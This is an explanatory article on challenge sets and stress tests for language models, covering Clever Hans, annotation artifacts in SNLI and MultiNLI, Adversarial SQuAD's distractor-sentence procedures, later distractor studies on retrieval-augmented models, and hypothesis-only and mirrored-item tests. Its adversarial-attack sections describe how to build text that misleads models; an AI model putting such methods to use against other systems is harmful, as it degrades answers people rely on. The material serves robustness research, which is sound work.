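# Challenge sets and stress tests: checking whether language models solve tasks for the intended reasons

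## Benchmarks, shortcuts and what a challenge set is

A challenge set is a collection of test questions built to check whether a language model has a particular ability or reaches its answers by some easier route. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Researchers usually compare these models on benchmarks, which are datasets with a scoring rule, most often accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning, so people may conclude that a model with a high score has that ability. Researchers build challenge sets because this conclusion can be wrong. Since 2017 they have built them for reading comprehension, judgements about sentence meaning, school mathematics and medical questions, and they have disagreed about what models'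 failures on these sets show.

### The usual evaluation

*Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of lecture slides by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, describes the standard procedure for testing a language system. Researchers create a dataset by a single process, then divide it into a training set and a test set that share no examples. They develop the system on the training set alone. When development is over, they measure the system's accuracy on the test set and report it as an estimate of how well the system handles new examples.

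Keeping the test set separate from the training data guards against memorisation, because a system that merely stored every training example with its answer would look perfect in training and then fail the test. It does not guard against shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right answer on common examples but is not the ability the task is meant to require. Researchers call a test set in-distribution when the same process produced it and the training data, and patterns in the training data then appear in the test set too. If the people who wrote the questions tended to put a certain word into the false statements, for example, a model that looks only for that word gets a good test score. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) surveyed 69 papers on this problem in *Beyond Leaderboards* and concluded that in-distribution data cannot reveal it.

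### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery. Von Osten wasn't deliberately deceiving anyone, since he sincerely believed Hans could do arithmetic.

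In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand to one side, where Hans could hear him but had trouble seeing him. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where he saw the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly did not. In another 11 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans saw him. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort does not explain the failures. When the taps reached the correct number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up slightly, and Hans stopped. Tapping until the head moves gives the right answer whenever someone who knows the answer is in view, which was always the case at exhibitions.

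In an earlier trial, von Osten's own blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen past them. Von Osten counted those as tests without sight. By his count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, far too often for luck, so the careless test would have wrongly suggested that Hans didn't rely on visual cues.

Pfungst also listed what had to be true if the head movements guided Hans. The movements should accompany every success and be missing or badly timed in the failures. A questioner who suppressed them should get wrong answers, and one who made them on purpose should be able to control the tapping. Pfungst reported that all of this held. In a series of 20 demonstrations that von Osten expected to fail, Hans got 95% wrong, always by tapping too many times, as expected if he was still waiting for the signal to stop.

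### Natural language inference

Much of the early work on challenge sets concerns natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled neutral. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which may or may not be true.

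These sentences come from the instructions for writers of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 people worked on it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus has 570,152 labelled pairs, divided into a training set of about 550,000 and development and test sets of 10,000 each.

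Whether "a boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic" depends on whether both sentences are about the same boat. The photographs mostly settled this old difficulty by tying both sentences to one scene. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people independently chose a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these pairs.

SNLI's premises are image captions, which describe little besides visible scenes. By 2017 the best models were also within a few points of human accuracy on it. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore made MultiNLI, which they introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of text, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. As with SNLI, a worker read a premise and wrote three hypotheses,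 one for each label. Although the paper's title calls MultiNLI a "challenge corpus", it is a benchmark rather than a challenge set, because it tests the whole task and doesn't target a particular shortcut.

Both datasets are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) reuses them to evaluate large language models. Both also contain hundreds of thousands of sentences that paid workers wrote to instructions, and the workers' writing habits turned out to create many shortcuts.

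### Challenge sets, new domains and attacks

Potts describes a second procedure alongside the standard one. Researchers build and assess the system however they like, then write a new test set of examples that they suspect or know will be hard for it, given its training data. A challenge set is evaluation data of this sort, built to test a specific ability or to make a suspected shortcut fail. Potts points out that researchers may simply want to learn whether a system handles negation or number words, rather than to defeat it. In 2018, Naik and colleagues gave the name "stress test" to a challenge set that isolates one phenomenon, usually with program-generated examples.

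A test on a new domain applies the same task to a different kind of text, without targeting a particular weakness. MultiNLI includes such a test, because only five of its ten kinds of text appear in the training set. Williams and colleagues trained a neural network called ESIM, then about the best available on SNLI, and it scored 72.3% on the familiar kinds of text and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. These similar scores do not establish robustness, because workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten kinds under much the same instructions, and a shortcut based on their habits would still have worked on the unfamiliar text. The same network, trained on MultiNLI, scored only 60.7% on SNLI, against 86.7% when it was trained on SNLI itself. This 26-point gap shows that the training data matters a great deal, but not what in the data the network was using.

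In an adversarial attack, someone starts from a model and an example and searches for a small edit that changes the model's answer. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) writes the search as

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l',\; l \neq l'$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original example and *x′* is the edited one. The search looks for the closest *x′* to which the model gives a different label. The formula includes only the model's labels, so using it means assuming that a small edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is often reasonable for images, because a change to the pixels can be too slight to see. It is less reliable for text, because adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

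An attack depends on the model *f*, so edits that make one model fail may not affect another. A challenge set stays fixed and can be used to test any number of models. Schlegel and colleagues use "adversarial" more loosely, for any data designed to lower the performance of a class of models without affecting human performance, which includes many challenge sets.

### Test suites before and after neural networks

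Challenge sets are older than the language models they now test. In January 1996, a research consortium called FraCaS published a set of handwritten inference problems. Bill MacCartney later put them into machine-readable form in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. The 346 problems fall under nine headings, such as quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis and comparatives. One problem gives the premise "Some delegates finished the survey on time" and asks whether some delegates finished the survey. The answer is "yes". Another gives the premise "No delegate finished the report on time" and asks whether no delegate finished the report. The answer is "don't know", since somebody may have finished late. A program that answered "yes" whenever the conclusion only dropped words from the premise would get the first problem right but the second wrong.

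The consortium wanted the set to cover the phenomena of meaning, not to expose shortcuts. The answer to 180 of the problems is a plain "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score 52%.

Developers of parsers and translation systems in the same period used similar collections, which they called test suites. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* lists the advantages that Lehmann and colleagues claimed for them in 1996: systematic coverage, control over the data, exhaustiveness, and the inclusion of ill-formed sentences, which a grammar ought to reject. Ordinary collections of text, by contrast, reflected how people really write. Test suites then became less popular for a couple of decades, which the survey tentatively attributes to the rise of large-scale statistical evaluation.

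Researchers returned to challenge sets after the arrival of neural networks, because the usual scores no longer distinguished between systems. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences, each with a single feature that French handles differently. One is "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us." The French verb must be plural to agree with "calls", although the nearest noun is the singular "mother". Three French speakers answered one question about each translation, in this case whether the verb agreed with its subject. Almost all the words were common in the training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain the errors.

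Google's translation system did best, with 68% of the sentences right. Differences on the challenge set did not match differences in BLEU, the usual automatic score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Two systems of the older phrase-based type were 2.3 BLEU points apart but differed by only 1% on the challenge set. The better of the two was only 0.4 BLEU points behind a neural system but differed from it by 21% on the challenge set. Some constructions had as few as three sentences, so the detailed breakdown is rough. Isabelle and colleagues also insisted that a random sample of real text is still necessary, because results on hand-picked difficulties do not predict how a system will do on ordinary text.

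### Shortcut learning

By 2020, similar failures had been found in several areas of machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed a common explanation in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a system could follow by where they fail. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass these two tests, but only the intended rule still works when the data changes in ways that should not matter.

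Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The researchers intended the network to use shape, but it could also tell the training pictures apart by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout would not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

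On this account, a shortcut requires both an opportunity in the data and a training method that exploits it. Training a classifier rewards any feature that separates the categories, even one that has little to do with what defines them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not by themselves remove the opportunities, because systematic patterns persist in them. They also resist calling the result a failure to generalise, since the star-and-moon network did apply its rule to new pictures, although the rule was wrong.

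They recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should never credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the high-level ability, but it doesn't establish which explanation is true. To show that a shortcut explanation is adequate, someone still has to identify the shortcut and show that it would produce the observed answers.

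Their criteria for a good test are a clear change in the data, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for most current models. Requiring difficulty is sensible advice on where to spend effort, but if researchers mainly publish the tests that models fail, those tests cannot show how often models rely on shortcuts in general.

### What a failure has to show

A low score on a challenge set is evidence of a shortcut only if researchers name the shortcut, work out how a model that follows it would answer the new items, and have evidence that people can answer those items correctly.

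Without a named shortcut, a low score shows a real effect but not its cause, as with ESIM's 26-point gap. Predicting the errors a shortcut would produce helps separate models that follow it from models that are simply confused. Suppose the shortcut gives "entailment" for every item in an NLI challenge set, and the correct label is always something else. A model that guesses among the three labels will be right about a third of the time. A model that follows the shortcut will almost never be right, and it will make the same error each time, as Hans did.

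Testing people on the same questions helps check the questions themselves. If people also get an item wrong, the item may be unclear or the answer key mistaken. Even in SNLI, where the sentences are ordinary, an individual worker's label matched the majority label only 89% of the time, and sentences that a program has edited or generated can be much stranger.

A challenge set can meet all of these conditions without showing why the model took the shortcut. Potts quotes a warning from Geiger and colleagues (2019) that a test may be unfair if the training data didn't contain enough to support the generalisation being tested. The failure is then due to the dataset at least as much as to the model. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a challenge set used only for testing shows what a model learned from its existing training data, while one with its own training examples can show whether that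 type of model can learn the ability at all.

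## Adversarial SQuAD: a misleading sentence added to the passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added an irrelevant sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD, a benchmark on which models were approaching human scores. The correct answers stayed the same, but the average score of sixteen published models fell by more than half.

### The task and its score

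The benchmark was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each question, the model has to find the answer in the paragraph, where it appears as a span, or run of consecutive words. One paragraph, about the quarterback Peyton Manning, mentions that John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, held the previous age record. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and the answer is "John Elway".

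Researchers score SQuAD answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that answers just "Elway" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The score for the whole dataset is the average F1 over all questions. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

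The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the paragraph in front of them and could easily write a question by rephrasing one of its sentences. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) point out in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* that a model can then learn to look for the answer wherever the paragraph's wording resembles the question's. If the question begins with "who", the model only has to pick a person's name from the matching sentence. Jia and Liang wanted to know whether the models had learned much more than that.

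### Building the distractor

Their main procedure, AddSent, starts by altering the question so that a statement made from the altered version can't answer the original. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that tend to occur in similar contexts. In the Elway example, 38 became 37 and "Super Bowl XXXIII" became "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and gave each a single stock answer, which for people was usually "Jeff Dean". About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The results can be odd, as when a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

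Next, five paid workers separately fix the errors in each sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent puts one of the remaining versions at the end of the paragraph. For the Elway question, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It changed one tested model's answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

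When several versions of the sentence are approved, AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it is partly an attack on that particular model. AddOneSent instead adds one approved sentence, chosen at random without running the model, so the test is the same for every model.

AddAny doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, searching for the sequence that most lowers the model's expected score. The search requires access to the model's probabilities for different answers, and it produces gibberish. A variant called AddCommon draws only on common words.

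### What models and people did

Jia and Liang tested sixteen models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. AddSent lowered the models' average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had developed the procedure on only four of the models, and the other twelve failed in much the same way. Under AddOneSent, the average was about 47. The ranking also changed, and the model with the best AddSent score, 46.6, had been seventh on the ordinary questions.

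They ran AddAny and AddCommon on the four development models only. AddAny reduced the models' average score from 75.7 to 6.7, and AddCommon reduced it to 46.1.

People scored 92.6 on the original questions, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. The 3.4-point drop under AddOneSent is the better estimate of how much the added sentences disturb people, because AddOneSent tests only one version of each item. The drop under AddSent is 13 points partly because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions. If five groups of people answer the same easy question, there is a fair chance that one group will make a mistake.

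When the four development models answered a question correctly without the added sentence but wrongly with it, their wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had caused one model to fail, and found only one that could count as answering the question. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the meaning almost unchanged.

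### Matching words

These results are consistent with a model that selects a suitable span from the part of the paragraph most similar to the question. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that the model's answer stays the same when the meaning changes. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881 closely matches the question's wording but describes a different person and year.

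The pattern of successes supports the same explanation. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of one model's successes, but in only 21.0% of its failures. A close match in the real text apparently made the model less likely to choose the distractor. The model was also fooled less often on short questions. Changing one word of a short question to create the distractor removes much of the resemblance between them, whereas a long question still shares many words with its distractor.

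AddCommon lowered scores by almost 30 points without trying to reuse the question's words, so word matching doesn't explain all the errors. Part of the drop caused by the gibberish was specific to each model. A single BiDAF network, one of the four development models, scored 4.8 on AddAny sequences chosen against it, but 57.1 on sequences chosen against a different network. The corresponding scores for AddSent were 34.3 and 40.3. AddSent's grammatical sentences exposed a weakness that the models shared, so they are better evidence of a common shortcut.

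Models learned that shortcut at least partly from SQuAD. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, note that training on SQuAD rarely penalised a model for choosing the sentence most like the question, because few examples made that the wrong choice.

### Retraining and the moved sentence

An obvious remedy is to train models on passages that contain misleading sentences. Jia and Liang generated one such sentence for every training question, skipping the human corrections to save money, and trained BiDAF on the original and altered examples together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its F1 on ordinary questions fell by less than a point.

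They then made a modified test, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different stock answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained model scored 39.2 on it, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

Wang and Bansal separated the two cues, using a stronger model descended from BiDAF. They also tried more varied training data, with distractors placed randomly in the paragraph and fake answers drawn from all SQuAD answers of the right type. The columns give the F1 for different versions of the test.

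| Training data | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor at random | First, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent examples | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied examples | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The first row shows that putting the distractor at the front does not in itself make the task harder. For the model trained on AddSent examples, moving the sentence to the front lowered its score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. Most of the model's apparent improvement therefore depended on the distractor's position. A model trained only with distractors at the front likewise did badly when they came last.

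Varied training removed both cues, and the model did about equally well on every version. This is an improvement, but all the test sentences still came from the same rewriting rules, so the model may have learned to recognise what those rules produce. *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes a similar problem with the number of distractors. An ELECTRA model trained with one distractor at the end of the passage scored below 35 when there were two or more. Training with four or five at the end raised its score above 75 for any number up to five at the end, and above 70 on most tests with distractors at the front. It still scored below 40 with exactly one at the front, and the author couldn't explain why.

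Chen and Tanrikulu checked for the position cue by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph. They gave a small ELECTRA model further training on 700 AddOneSent items, a method called inoculation. The model's F1 rose by about 10 points on AddOneSent but by only 5 on the shuffled version. Before this training, shuffling had lowered its F1 by just two points, so the disrupted paragraphs don't explain the smaller gain.

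A good AddSent score therefore means little if the model has trained on similar examples. This is hard to rule out for a recent model trained on large amounts of web text, because the data and code have been public since 2017.

### Later models on the same test

Models that learned from large amounts of general text before training on SQuAD did better, though their scores still dropped a lot. The smaller version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, scored 51.0 on AddSent and 63.4 on AddOneSent, according to *QAInfomax* (2019). *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that the accuracy of RoBERTa-Large, a larger successor to BERT, fell from 85.8% to 61.5% when AddSent was used to select misleading sentences for that specific model.

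Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, report a best F1 of 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, each within ten points of the same model's ordinary score. The improvement since 2017 is large, but its exact size depends on the scoring method and the choice of items. Counting only each item's worst result gives a lower score than averaging over all versions. Of the 1,787 AddOneSent items that Chen and Tanrikulu used, 1,059 contained no distractor. Their model gave exactly the right answer to 74.7% of those and 45.3% of the items with one, so its overall average understated the effect of the added sentence.

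Harder distractors still affected GPT-4, the best model of the next generation. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested it on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Adding two plausible fake paragraphs lowered its F1 by 7 points, and adding four lowered it by 14.

### Irrelevant text since 2025

Many current systems search for documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval. The search often returns passages about the wrong year or the wrong person, much like AddSent's distractors.

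The closest recent parallel is *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which has 959 multiple-choice questions. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One added statement truthfully gives the wage for 2016, and another falsely gives that figure as the wage for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), each on questions it could already answer without added text.

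Given only the true statement about the other year, place or person, the models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. This fell to 0.9% when the correct passage was also present, as it always is in AddSent. With the correct passage present, false statements misled the models much more often, in 21.0% of cases, and in 38.1% when the false statement came first. But a false statement contradicts the correct passage, so the model has to choose between conflicting answers, a problem AddSent is designed to avoid.

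The 0.9% suggests the simple form of the trick rarely works on these models. But the conditions were easy, because the models had already learned the answers and each passage was a single claim that named its year, place or person.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger effects in stronger models. They tested models on eleven existing benchmarks after adding random documents, random chat histories or distractors that a language model had tailored to each question. On MultihopRAG, which requires facts from several documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 with nothing added, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a tailored distractor. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 70.0 to 41.0 with a random document but only to 63.3 with a tailored distractor. A single shortcut such as word matching would not produce both results.

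Tailored distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across all eleven benchmarks from 77.8 to 48.0. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary mean falls from about 80 to 57. The researchers filtered out distractors that helped with the answer, but their main results include no human scores, so it is harder than with AddSent to tell how much of the drop comes from distractors that would also confuse people.

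Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when it contains no competing answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and found that this lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin". They studied five fairly small open models and traced part of the effect to about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Blocking those heads from attending to the irrelevant sentence recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. The effect may be related to the 2017 AddCommon results, although AddCommon searched for words that hurt performance, while these sentences were just off-topic.

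Results for newer commercial models are patchier. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), outdated documents lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by 6.3 points. Neither their number nor the position of the correct document made a significant difference, unlike in the retrained models of 2018. The experiments left out the larger GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because testing each could cost nearly $900. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 64.2 without any documents and 53.7 with a full set. That set mixed useful and irrelevant documents, so some of the drop may come from difficulty using the useful ones.

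## Answering with part of the input missing: hypothesis-only classifiers and the argument reasoning test

Jia and Liang looked for shortcuts by adding text to each item, but researchers can also do so by removing text. A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of each example, such as an NLI hypothesis without its premise. If the missing part is essential, the model should do no better than the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. A higher score means that the remaining text contains clues to the answer.

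### Natural language inference without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tried this on SNLI and MultiNLI with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. Without the premises, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text that appear in the training set, against a baseline of 35.4%, and 52.3% on unfamiliar kinds. The clues also worked on the unfamiliar kinds, as expected if they came from the workers' habits.

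Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artifacts, meaning patterns that the writing process leaves in a dataset and that give away the label. To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose there are 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and "nobody" appears in 60 of them, 54 of which are contradictions. The top is 54/3,000, or 0.018, and the bottom is 60/3,000 × 1/3, or about 0.0067. The ratio is 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 0.99. If only 20 of the 60 were contradictions, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. A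 word that appeared once would get the highest possible PMI for its label, on almost no evidence. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which brings the score of such a word close to zero.

The words with the highest scores suggest how the workers quickly wrote three sentences for each premise. For contradictions, they often used negations such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For neutral hypotheses, the workers added a purpose or a detail that the premise left open. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does it "to help provide for her family". For entailments, they replaced specific words with generic ones, so a dog became an animal and a guitar became an instrument.

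The length of a hypothesis was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. Some workers apparently made entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of entailment.

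The classifier must have combined many clues to get this result, because none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of contradictions.

### The Easy and Hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues then used the classifier to divide each test set into Easy items, which it answered correctly, and Hard items, which it did not. They tested three leading neural networks on both subsets, this time with the premises included. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on its Hard ones. On MultiNLI items from the kinds of text seen in training, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that overall scores had overstated the models' ability.

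The drop supports that conclusion, but the Hard score also shows that the networks used more than fastText's cues. FastText scores zero on the Hard items by definition, so a network that used only the same cues would have scored close to zero. Some of the drop may also have other causes, such as ambiguous sentences that would be difficult for any model.

The Hard items also contain artifacts. If researchers remove the contradictions that contain "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" will be neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels. Removing Easy items would also remove useful examples, such as those that infer "animal" from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact doesn't make any individual example wrong. The problem is how the clues are distributed across the labels, so they suggest balancing the clues instead of deleting examples.

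Later models narrowed the gap. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, report that RoBERTa scored 82.7% on SNLI's Hard subset and 91.7% on the full test set. They also built a stricter subset using phrases that strongly predict a label in the training data. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. The subset contains test items in which every such phrase points to a wrong label, and RoBERTa scored 75.8% on it. It scored 98.9% on items in which every such phrase points to the right label.

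### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets with a neural network. The network beat the majority baseline on six of them, with the largest gain on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. It scored 86.6% on SPR, a dataset generated automatically from another task's annotations. The best published result on SPR for a model with access to the premises was 80.6%.

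The network did no better than the majority baseline on the other four. One of these, DPR, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. For the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient", a program makes two hypotheses by replacing "they" with "people" and with "dogs". The two hypotheses contain nearly the same words, so workers' habits are unlikely to distinguish them. But the network beat the baseline on SPR, whose hypotheses also came from a program, so how a dataset was made did not reliably predict the result.

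Poliak and colleagues add that a model can answer correctly without the premise and without relying on an artifact. One hypothesis in their collection is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model could accept because it is true. They think using such knowledge may be part of understanding language, though it is not what NLI is supposed to test.

### The argument reasoning test

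In 2019 a partial-input test overturned an apparently impressive result on a benchmark for reasoning about arguments. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the benchmark of the same name. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the model has to choose between two warrants, assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. If the reason is "It's raining" and the claim is "You should take an umbrella", the warrant might be "It is bad to get wet". The wrong option, called the alternative, supports the opposite claim.

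Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained the larger version of BERT on the task 20 times. Its best run scored 77%, close to the average of about 80% for people without training. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the items require outside knowledge that the training data, with only 1,210 examples, doesn't supply.

Counting words in the warrants revealed one clue, the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of all items, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. In the test set that figure was only 52%, so "not" alone can't explain the test score. Niven and Kao found weaker clues in other common words, including "is", "do" and "are". BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, which suggests that it combined subtler patterns.

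Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without claims or reasons, and the best run scored 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. They added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the full 77%. The addition is not convincing, because it uses only the best of several runs. The median score fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% when BERT also had the reasons.

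Niven and Kao's next experiment is much stronger evidence. Each alternative supports the opposite claim, so they could make a mirrored copy of every item by negating the claim and switching which answer is correct. The table paraphrases one such pair.

| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a monopoly that does harm | Google is a monopoly that does harm |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to search with Google | Nobody is forced to search with Google |
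| Correct warrant | Rival search sites don't send users to Google | Rival search sites all send users to Google |
| Alternative | Rival search sites all send users to Google | Rival search sites don't send users to Google |

A model that considers only the warrants will choose the same one both times and be right exactly once. After training on the original items, BERT scored 53% on the combined test set in its best run and 50% in the median, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

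That conclusion holds for BERT trained on this dataset, but the experiment doesn't show what the model could have learned from better data. Niven and Kao also note that a model trained on mirrored items scores above chance. They attribute this to new patterns linking the words of the claims and the warrants, a source of clues that balancing the warrants had left in place.

The 2017 paper had come close to the same finding. It reports that when researchers added reversed arguments to the training data, their networks did no better than guessing. It presents this as a sign that nobody could solve the task from words and phrases alone. In hindsight, the reversed arguments had probably cancelled the clues the networks needed.

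In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling compared BERT's result to the performances of the horse Clever Hans and recommended routine "dataset ablations". Researchers would remove part of the input, shuffle its words or randomly replace its nouns and verbs, then check whether scores fell as they should. Until a dataset passed such checks, they would describe a good result as performance on that dataset rather than on the task.

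### Whether models use the clues

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains clues to the answer, but a model that receives the whole input might still ignore them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing the premises of SNLI items and leaving the hypotheses unchanged. They chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed the girl in a lush green field, which contradicted the hypothesis, and the edited premise placed her on an ox in the Sahara, which entailed it.

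A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get these items wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, averaged about 73% on 300 edited items, while a word-based model that also had the premises scored 16%. RoBERTa was clearly using the premises, but its average was below the 91% it scored on the ordinary test set, and it scored only 42% on items edited from neutral to entailment. The details and purposes that workers added to neutral hypotheses may still have influenced it, although the edited items may also have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger accept that artifacts can lead models to adopt shortcuts, but argue that a partial-input score can't prove that a model has done so.

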